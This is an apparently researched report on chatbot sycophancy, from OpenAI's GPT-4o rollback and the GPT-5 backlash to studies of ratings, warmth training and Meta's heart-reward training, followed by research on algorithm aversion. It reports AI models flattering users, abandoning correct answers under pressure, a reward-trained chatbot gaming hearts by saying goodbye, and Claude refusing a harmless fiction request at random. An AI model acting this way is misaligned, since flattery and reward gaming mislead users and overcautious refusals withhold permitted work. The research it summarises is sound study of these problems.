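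In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That remedy looks doubtful if the four employees are right about HH, because next-day return, a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up, favoured HH too. A few days later, OpenAI promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when the A/B tests look good, which is a better remedy.

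An average can hide strong dislike, which may explain why the test users liked HH and the public hated it. If 600 out of 1,000 users slightly prefer a new version, 300 notice no difference and 100 hate it, the A/B test counts as a success even though those 100 users post screenshots of what they hate. People may also enjoy being called a genius until they find out that ChatGPT says it to everyone.

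### GPT-5 and the demand for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company graded the model's replies for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward signal, so training now discouraged flattery. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score (lower is better) fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the fast model that succeeded it. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

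One weakness of these figures is that OpenAI trained the model on much the same kind of score that it then reported. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepts that less blatant flattery is a large improvement for now, but raises the concern that models trained this way will learn to hide their flattery, as people do when theirs is too obvious. Two outside results support OpenAI on a related point, though neither concerns everyday flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, and that an MIT lab found a significant improvement in simulated crises.

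The release also took away most users' menu for choosing GPT-4o or another older model, without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost immediately. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, Altman announced that GPT-4o would return, and paying users got it back. He called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people "depended on in their workflows".

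OpenAI gave in to angry users twice in four months, over opposite complaints. In April, vocal users objected to flattery, which OpenAI's own Model Spec discourages, so giving in brought the product closer to the company's standard. In August, they rejected a model that met that standard better. Following the loudest complaints would have worked well in April, when following A/B tests had already failed, but it would have been much harder to defend in August.

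### What people missed about GPT-4o

The August complaints are harder to defend because GPT-5 made fewer errors on average than GPT-4o. According to the system card, the share of factual claims containing an error was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, and the share of replies with at least one major error was 44% lower. Those tests used prompts like those in real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. The gain was small without web access. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-main answered 46% correctly and GPT-4o 44%.

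Some users could still have been right that their own results got worse. GPT-5 sent each question to a faster or a slower model, and switched to a smaller one when people reached their usage limits. Someone who had always chosen o3, an older model that reasons at length, might now get the fast one. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) lists complaints about shorter answers, slower replies and tighter limits, and a suspicion that OpenAI was cutting costs. A lower rate of factual errors also doesn't help a novelist who finds the new model's ideas dull.

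The most detailed count of complaints comes from X, where people protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers coded each post for features including practical dependence on GPT-4o and emotional attachment to it. The breakdown below counts posts that expressed both separately.

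| What the post expressed | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment only | 309 | 21% |
| Practical dependence only | 99 | 7% |
| Both | 93 | 6% |
| Neither | 981 | 66% |

Practical dependence includes worse output, interrupted work and carefully developed prompts that no longer produced the same results, so complaints about accuracy would be only part of those 192 posts. Even some people who used GPT-4o for work mentioned tone. One of them didn't care whether the new model was smarter, because "a lot of smart people are assholes".

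The sample probably exaggerates attachment. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and someone annoyed by a wrong answer from GPT-5 had no reason to use a hashtag about saving GPT-4o. Lai also calls the loss of choice a key catalyst that turned private grievances into a protest about rights. The posts do use the language of rights, and one user called being able to "pick who I talk to" a basic right. But the study measured which themes appeared together, and that can't show what caused the protest.

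*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, who compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after GPT-5's release. The share of negative posts on ChatGPT's forum rose from 20% to 33%, and more posts expressed sadness or anger about a loss. About 15% of the posts about losing an attachment also mentioned mental health. The researchers found a similar but larger change among users of Replika, a companion app, after it removed erotic roleplay in 2023. Negative posts there rose from 13% to 38%, for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

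ChatGPT's reputation on Reddit was already getting worse, so part of the 13-point increase might have happened anyway. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) studied 668,000 posts about AI products and found that the share of posts about OpenAI's models that were negative rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. But that trend amounts to about 0.12 percentage points a week, or half a point over a month, which is too slow to account for the jump.

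*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models, concludes that empathy did not change between them. It suggests that the protest makes sense as grief over a lost companion, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". That is too sweeping, because a designer whose prompts suddenly stop working has lost something real, even if the new model is better on average. Still, the August complaints seem to have been largely about tone and attachment, with accuracy a minor part. The users' best argument was about access, since OpenAI could have given them notice without making GPT-5 flatter anyone. Platformer recommends at least several months' notice.

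### Did warmth bring the flattery back?

OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o for paying users left GPT-5 unchanged for everyone else. In mid-August the company retuned GPT-5 itself. In a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, OpenAI said it was adding "small, genuine touches" such as "Good question" or "Great start". It also said internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy" compared with GPT-5's previous personality. Some users had liked the plainer version. One asked OpenAI not to make a silent majority suffer for a vocal minority, and wanted a chatbot that would "dispense information parsimoniously".

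Whether the company's statement is true depends partly on what it counted as sycophancy. The words "Good question" can't by themselves increase sycophancy if the term means agreeing with false claims, but they can if it includes unearned praise, unless ChatGPT says them only about good questions. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in replies where it hadn't before.

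The size of the test also matters, and OpenAI's announcement gave no figures. If 5% of replies were sycophantic before the change and 6% after it, and OpenAI graded 1,000 replies from each version, it would detect the difference only about one time in six by the usual statistical standard. Otherwise, it could truthfully report that its tests showed no rise, even though flattery had become a fifth more common in a product with 700 million weekly users.

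Comparing each version only with the one before it can also miss small changes that add up. Five successive increases of 10%, each too small to notice, amount to an increase of 61%. OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-5's manner. It made GPT-5.1 Instant, released later in 2025, "warmer by default" and more conversational, and more changes followed in 2026. Comparing each new version with the original GPT-5 of 7 August would show whether the flattery had gradually returned.

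Outside research doesn't settle the matter either. Experiments on other models have found that training for warmth can make them less accurate, but adding a few friendly phrases is a much smaller change. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models' replies to accounts of personal and work conflicts. GPT 5.4, released after several rounds of changes in tone, scored in the middle, well below the most flattering models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests that OpenAI hadn't fully returned to the chatbot of April 2025, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the August change. OpenAI's statement about that change is plausible, but nobody outside the company can check it.

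### Code Orange

In October OpenAI moved towards both caution and warmth. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 to recognise distress better, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that this work cut replies that fell short of the company's standard in sensitive conversations by 65–80%, and compares the new model with the 15 August default. In mid-October Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could therefore be friendlier again to users who wanted that.

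The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of it from four employees with access to the company's Slack, who said Turley wrote that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

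This is strong evidence that managers saw the safer model's low engagement as a business problem. It isn't evidence that they ordered more flattery, since a company can also gain users with a faster product or a better image generator. But if the employees' account is right, HH had also brought people back, so OpenAI can't tell from the number of daily users whether it has made ChatGPT better or just more flattering.

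The release notes for the following months show the company still adjusting ChatGPT's manner.

| Date | Model | Change in manner |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, and better at adapting its tone |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and dead ends |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
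| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, with fewer long or bullet-heavy replies |

Not all of these changes made ChatGPT more ingratiating. Five months after the Code Orange, OpenAI cut back on teasers, which exist to keep people reading. The March change to caveats is harder to judge. OpenAI said it directly reflected user feedback. Most people would welcome fewer unnecessary caveats, but users who dislike a necessary one will send the same complaint.

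### GPT-4o's retirement

In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It added that newer models now offered similar warmth through settings, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until 3 April.

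The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o because it is a share of all ChatGPT users, and only paying customers could choose the model. If 5% of daily users paid, about 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that 0.1% came to about 100,000 people. Some tried to build copies of the model, and thousands of messages about it flooded the live chat of a podcast on which Altman was a guest. These users found GPT-5.2 cold, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails to discourage the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o.

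This time OpenAI didn't give way. It had handled the complaint about access better than in August, giving two weeks' notice after six months in which everyone knew the model would eventually be retired. It had also answered the complaint about tone by letting people choose a friendlier style. But it couldn't satisfy people who were attached to GPT-4o itself without running the model indefinitely. The clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some of them might grieve as they would for a friend. That is a good reason to retire a model gently, but OpenAI had come to regard the same attachment as a risk.

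### Learning to disagree

In autumn 2026, OpenAI was again stressing that ChatGPT should contradict people when they are wrong. PCW Plus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report from October, presents this as the approaching end of ChatGPT's years as a yes-man. But the measurements it cites are the ones OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025, so they don't show recent progress. In September, TechRadar's *View your relationship to the user as one of equals* had reported on an OpenAI persona instruction that also told the model to "feel no obligation to be subservient".

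A new edition of the Model Spec states the aim more carefully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what a person "really" wants. For example, ChatGPT may tell a user who is about to send an angry email that he could regret it, but it shouldn't treat its guess about his regret as his decision. Mowshowitz thinks many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do when the choice is hard.

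Tests of how models behave have had mixed results. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, some users say ChatGPT flatters as much as ever, but the reporter found otherwise in five tests. Illingworth's *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (2026) describes a study by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers objected to climate answers that 15 models had got right. All 15 abandoned a significant share of them, mostly at the first objection, but the study doesn't give results for each model. Illingworth then put three false climate claims to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini under three kinds of pressure. Only ChatGPT gave way, after Illingworth claimed to be a scientist. Nine conversations per model are anecdotal evidence and too few to rank the models, but they show that the problem OpenAI set out to fix in 2025 hadn't gone away.

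Anthropic has received the opposite complaint. In July, Grush (2026) wrote in *I used to love Claude* that newer Claude models had become preachy and suspicious. Of the 168 votes in a poll of the site's readers, 36% agreed that Claude pushed back too hard and 39% reported no problems. People with a grievance are more likely to read such an article and vote, so the poll doesn't show how common the problem is. Grush got the most pushback from three models, including Sonnet 4.6, which was also the least sycophantic of the ten in the five-level comparison. Some people may well find a model more annoying when it validates them less.

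But Grush's main example concerns inconsistent refusals and has little to do with flattery. He asked Claude to help with a story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on religious claims. Claude refused, even after he explained that it was fiction. He then entered the same prompts in a new conversation with the same model, and it wrote the scenario without objecting. Anthropic's policy on such stories, whatever it is, can't require both responses. If Anthropic treated his complaint as a request for a more agreeable chatbot, it might train Claude to contradict people less, but Claude could still refuse harmless stories at random.

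## Whether users' ratings of chatbots track accuracy

OpenAI changed many things at once between models, so the disputes over ChatGPT in 2025 don't show whether people usually give higher ratings to a chatbot that is right more often. Experimenters can change less at once, and several have compared people's opinions of versions of a single model, some made more agreeable than others.

### One model, four personas

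Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both a chatbot's accuracy and how much people liked it. They used standing instructions to give GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, different personas. The "objective" persona had to put accuracy before agreement and change its position only if the user offered a good reason. The "soft-sycophantic" persona agreed first and raised concerns gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" persona never told users they were wrong. A baseline version had no extra instructions.

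The accuracy test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. After the model answered, a simulated user repeatedly challenged it and argued for an incorrect answer. All four personas scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test without such pressure, so they differed in how readily they gave in rather than in what they knew.

To measure approval, the researchers recruited 200 people and randomly assigned each to one persona. Participants discussed three proposals with their assigned persona: stricter content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They then rated each conversation on five-point scales. Mean satisfaction was 3.76 for the objective persona and 4.41 for the baseline, and mean trust was 3.73 and 4.26, respectively.

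| Persona | Correct at the end, under pressure | Satisfaction compared with the baseline (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 0.64 points lower |
| Baseline | 59.6% | – |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.17 points lower |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.12 points lower |

Only the first of these differences from the baseline is statistically significant. Neither sycophantic persona beat the baseline on satisfaction, trust or respect, although the hard-sycophantic one should have scored highest if people simply liked flattery. One reason may be that the baseline was already very agreeable. In one test, it matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of a neutral model. A mean of 4.41 out of 5 also leaves little room for improvement.

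In a second study, 198 people each wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. The persona could comment on the drafts but not rewrite them. An AI grader scored the emails from 0 to 5 without knowing which persona had helped. Scores rose by 0.30 points on average between first and final drafts, and Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in final quality between the personas. The results are still compatible with an advantage of up to 0.18 points for the objective persona over the baseline, more than half the average gain.

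The study's findings are limited because the ratings and the accuracy scores came from different tasks. Questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics have no verifiable answer, so people who gave the objective persona low ratings weren't rejecting answers shown to be correct. The study also didn't separate tone from agreement. The objective persona was instructed to skip unnecessary praise, keep its answers brief and point out flaws even when nobody had asked, so people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement.

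### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the effects of agreement and friendly style separately. They chose four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all of which the forum had decided against the person asking. Participants imagined being that person and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. Half the replies sounded like a close friend and half like a machine. Participants rated the replies that took their side about 9% higher in quality, while the friendly style made no significant difference to that rating. So agreement can raise ratings on its own, at least when the subject is the user's own conduct.

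A second experiment used only the machine-like replies and told some participants that a person had written them. In a third, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of sycophantic replies in each experiment, compared with non-sycophantic ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality |
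|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, two styles | 804 | +62% | −28% | +9% |
| Imagined dispute, "human" or "AI" author | 801 | +43% | −21% | +15% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received non-sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice.

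In the second experiment, people rated the quality of the same reply about 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale when they thought a human had written it. Their ratings therefore didn't depend only on the advice.

The live chat is weaker evidence about accuracy than the imagined disputes, where the forum's verdict at least provided a standard. In the live chat, the researchers told the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, the study's preprint). Nobody checked who had been in the right, so that chatbot presumably condemned some people who had done nothing wrong.

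None of the three experiments included a neutral reply, because participants tended to read neutrality as approval. The gap in ratings could therefore mean that people reward support or that they punish criticism. Naveed and Fain's results fit the second explanation better, because in their study extra sycophancy did not raise ratings and objectivity lowered them considerably.

### Novices who liked both chatbots

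In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used a task whose results anyone could check. They asked 24 undergraduates to fix two small machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. The students spent 10 to 15 minutes on each program, using a chatbot that confirmed their mistaken ideas about the errors for one and a chatbot that tended to correct those ideas for the other.

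Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% result is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Individual results varied widely, but the average difference is fairly large, about 0.7 standard deviations of the differences between each student's two results.

Yet the students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. With 24 people, the study could have missed a small difference in ratings, but probably not one as large as the difference in results. One student refused to believe the chatbot's correct warning about a fault in a program, ignored it, and then gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because of it.

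Students' answers to narrower questions distinguished the chatbots better. Students gave the corrective chatbot higher marks for suggesting alternative ideas, and they were more likely to say that their program had improved. They could check whether it had improved themselves because the program displayed its scores.

Only seven of the 24 students noticed a difference between the chatbots related to sycophancy. Several others thought they had asked one of the chatbots worse questions. But when the researchers asked about everyday use, half the students described chatbots that kept changing their answers to agree with the user. One said this agreement "makes me take things with a grain of salt" and would have preferred a rude chatbot.

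Many users share that dislike of flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from ChatGPT's Reddit forum in the second half of 2025. One user had tested ChatGPT with deliberately weak business ideas, and it endorsed every one. Others tested it by asking Claude or Gemini the same question, or by pretending to be someone else. Some users, particularly those who were isolated or coping with trauma, wanted the affirmation. Noshin and colleagues searched for words related to flattery, so their sample can't show how common any of these attitudes are.

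The user with the weak business ideas could test the chatbot because they already knew the right answer. Most people can't run that test because, like the students, they ask a chatbot when they don't know the answer.

### What raters reward when they compare replies

AI companies also collect ratings in bulk. Typically, a person picks the better of two replies to the same message, and the company trains a model on thousands of such choices. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed a set of these choices that Anthropic had released, comparing the replies on 23 features. Other things being equal, raters preferred replies that matched the user's beliefs and preferences, and this match was consistently one of the best predictors of their choice. They also preferred truthful replies.

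This finding led to the common explanation that chatbots flatter people because raters taught them to. But agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, reanalyzed Anthropic's data and two other datasets, using an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid. Each figure below is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

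| Data set | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | Paid raters imagining they were the user | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public site | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Raters from five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Raters' overall preference for agreement is weak, and a good part of it comes from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the simple story that raters reward agreement is doubtful. Their table includes a serious exception from Chatbot Arena, where the raters were ordinary users and the preference for agreement was far stronger when people were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery in such cases made people less willing to apologise.

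Even a deployer that stopped using human ratings could end up with a sycophantic model. Companies often use another AI model to grade replies during training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with graders that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than with graders that de-emphasised them. Adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models, without further training.

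### Training a model to be warm

A deployer might hope to use ratings to improve a chatbot's tone without affecting its accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this is possible in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The Oxford researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content and facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

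The warm models made more errors on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and the original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11 points when the user added a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and to about 12 points when the user said they were sad.

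Any extra training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the originals. The cold and warm replies may have differed in more than warmth, but this control makes it unlikely that extra training itself caused the warm models' added errors. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but their error rates were still 7 points higher after adjusting for length.

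The reason a warmer style would produce wrong answers is less clear. The researchers suggest that people who write warmly also often avoid contradicting others, and that models learn the two habits together. That would explain the extra errors when users state false beliefs, but it doesn't fully explain the extra errors on trivia questions where the user has expressed no belief to contradict.

AI companies use more elaborate training than the researchers did, and could reward warmth and accuracy together. The effect was also smaller and less consistent when the researchers asked for warmth through standing instructions instead of training. But a company could easily miss the problem, because nearly all the warm models matched the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

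### Training a model to earn hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe what happened when Meta made user approval a training target. As the measure, they chose the heart emoji, or "Love Reaction", that people can attach to a reply from Meta's chatbot. Hearts are easy to interpret and correlate with continued use. When a person's share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

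The training worked like this:

1. Collect a million replies, including 100,000 that had received a heart.
2. Train a model to predict the probability that a reply will get one.
3. Use that prediction as a reward signal, alongside separate signals for helpfulness and safety.

Han and colleagues then compared versions with different weights on hearts, using at least a million live prompts for each.

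| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes appeared because people often give a heart when they finish a pleasant conversation. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart, so the training rewarded saying it. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still writing. Both trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original and became more cheerful in tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

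Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. In exchange, the average helpfulness score fell by 16%.

Han and colleagues at Meta don't report how the training affected factual accuracy. Their prediction model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and they considered it useful only for tone and style. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, however, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts. A deployer could easily mistake those scores for a measure of quality, much as OpenAI put too much weight on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before the GPT-4o rollback. Han and colleagues recommend using the model only alongside separate checks, including one for factual accuracy.

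### When a rating can measure accuracy

Suppose two chatbots answer questions about tax. A plain one gets 10% of its answers wrong, and a charming one gets 20% wrong. Users disapprove of every answer in which they notice an error. They approve of 80% of the plain chatbot's other answers and 85% of the charming one's.

| Share of errors that users notice | Approval of the plain chatbot | Approval of the charming chatbot |
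|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 85% |
| A quarter | 78% | 81% |
| All | 72% | 68% |

With these invented numbers, the more accurate chatbot gets the better ratings only if users notice more than about 56% of the errors. They may not learn of a mistake until the tax office writes to them, long after they rated the answer. A deployer could get more informative ratings by asking again once the outcome is known, or by asking about something the user can see, as Bo and colleagues did when they asked whether the program had improved. For everything else, the deployer needs to test the chatbot on questions with known answers.

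Ratings are much better evidence of how a conversation felt than of whether the chatbot was accurate, because users know how it felt to them. Naveed and Fain told their objective persona to be respectful, but participants gave it only 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona. A deployer should try to fix this defect, but given what happened to the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm, the deployer should then measure accuracy again, including with users who are sad or mistaken.

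None of these experiments had participants rate the chatbot again after learning which of its answers were wrong. A change in the ratings would suggest that participants had wanted accuracy but couldn't recognise it, while if the ratings stayed the same, giving users better information wouldn't be enough to make their approval a safe training target.

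## Why people turn away from more accurate algorithms

In the forecasting experiments reported in *Algorithm Aversion*, the 2015 study that gave the phenomenon its name, Dietvorst and colleagues let some people see a statistical model's mistakes and, in many cases, compare them with a person's. Most of those who could compare the two saw the model do better, but they were still less willing to rely on it than people who had not seen its forecasts.

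### Betting on a forecast

Participants in the first study played an admissions officer at a business school. They read eight facts about a real former student, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how successful the student had been, as a percentile among classmates. A model made the same forecasts from the same kind of data. The study had two stages:

1. The researchers divided people at random into four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and saw how far off they were. Another saw the model's forecasts and errors, a third saw both, and a fourth skipped this stage.
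2. Everyone chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies of this kind with 2,367 people. In two of them, people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. In another, they chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. People made larger errors than the model in every study, by 15–29% in forecasts about students and 90–97% in those about airline passengers.

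In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Of the 741 people who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts, 610 saw the model make smaller errors on average. Even these 610 chose the model less often than people who hadn't seen its results, although the difference was not statistically significant in one study. Seeing a human forecaster's errors did not significantly reduce bets on the human.

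Seeing the model's results did not always make people much less willing to bet on it. In the biggest airline study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state exactly right, 63% of those who hadn't seen its results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

### What people learned from the errors

Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. In the first study, people with no experience of the model guessed that 47% of its forecasts would be within 5 percentiles of the truth. The average bonus for ten of the model's forecasts was $1.78, which implies that the real figure was about 18%. People who had watched only the model make forecasts guessed 28%, which was closer but still too high.

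People also overrated their own forecasts. Those with no experience guessed that 37% of theirs would be close enough, but only about 14% were. Those who saw both sets of results still rated the model slightly higher than themselves, at 37% to 32%. Yet across the studies, most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human. Many seem to have wanted the model to be clearly better before they would choose it over a human.

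Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later proposed another explanation, according to Chicago Booth. In their account, people feel the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one more strongly than the same difference between two bad forecasts. Suppose a model is always off by 4, while a person is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The person's average error is larger, at 5. But if disappointment grows with the square root of the error, the average disappointment is 2 with the model and about 1.6 with the person, so the person seems the better choice.

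This alone can't explain the 2015 results, because participants thought the model was more likely than the human to be exactly right. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists other causes, including moral discomfort, a belief that experts have knowledge that an algorithm lacks, and a wish to stay in control.

### A small right to adjust

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they had a little control over its forecasts. Participants made 20 forecasts after learning the model's average error. One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own. If they chose the model, a second group could adjust every forecast by a limited amount, and a third could change up to 10 of the 20 by any amount.

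| Forecasting task | Participants | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | When they could adjust each forecast | When they could replace ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School test scores, laboratory | 288 | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| Airline passengers, online | 1,040 | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| School test scores, online | 816 | 47% | 71% (by up to 10), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) | – |

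People who could adjust a forecast by only 2 percentiles chose the model about as often as those who could adjust it by 10. On average, people also adjusted forecasts less than they were allowed to, by 5 percentiles when the limit was 10 and by 1.3 when it was 2.

A fourth study tested whether this goodwill lasts once people have experience with the model. People who could adjust the model in a first round of forecasts were more satisfied with the process than people who could not, and their satisfaction fell less when they learned how large their errors had been. For the next round, 30% of them chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to adjust it.

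### When the trade pays off

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and people are right 75% of the time. If 40% of people use the model when they can't adjust its answers, and the rest rely on their own judgment, overall accuracy is 0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 75% = 81%. Now suppose that letting people make small adjustments lowers the model's accuracy to 88% but raises the share who use it to 75%. Overall accuracy rises to 0.75 × 88% + 0.25 × 75%, or about 85%.

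The gain disappears if people's changes reduce accuracy too much. At 75% acceptance, the adjusted model has to stay above 83% accuracy to beat the fixed one. In the airline study, people who could replace ten forecasts chose the model far more often than those who couldn't change it, but their forecasts were no more accurate overall. Some made large changes, and those who rejected the model forecast especially badly.

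Adjustment also does harm if most people already accept the model. In the example, the unadjusted version is better once more than 65% of people use it. An employer who can require its use would get the full 90%, though staff might be less happy.

The calculation assumes that the people who reject the model predict no better than anyone else. If they were right 92% of the time because they had information the model lacked, persuading them to use it would make the results worse. Most of the bail judges who overrode their algorithm had no such advantage, but some professionals do. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain forecasters whose large adjustments improved the forecasts while their small ones didn't. A tight limit on the size of adjustments would have blocked the ones that helped.

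Many decisions can't be adjusted slightly, such as whether an immigration supervisor releases someone or whether a goal counts. The nearest equivalent is to let people replace some of the algorithm's decisions with their own, which didn't reliably improve accuracy in these experiments.

### People who prefer the algorithm

Other experiments have found that people trust algorithms more than they trust other people. In six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. They did so when estimating something in a picture and when forecasting how popular songs would be or whether people would be attracted to each other.

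The preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was a person's own estimate instead of another adviser's. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, and Logg and colleagues found that ignoring the advice made them less accurate. A deployer that tests its system on the general public may therefore overestimate how readily professionals will use it.

These results fit the 2015 experiments better than the names "aversion" and "appreciation" suggest. Dietvorst's participants also had more confidence in the model than in the human until they saw the model's results.

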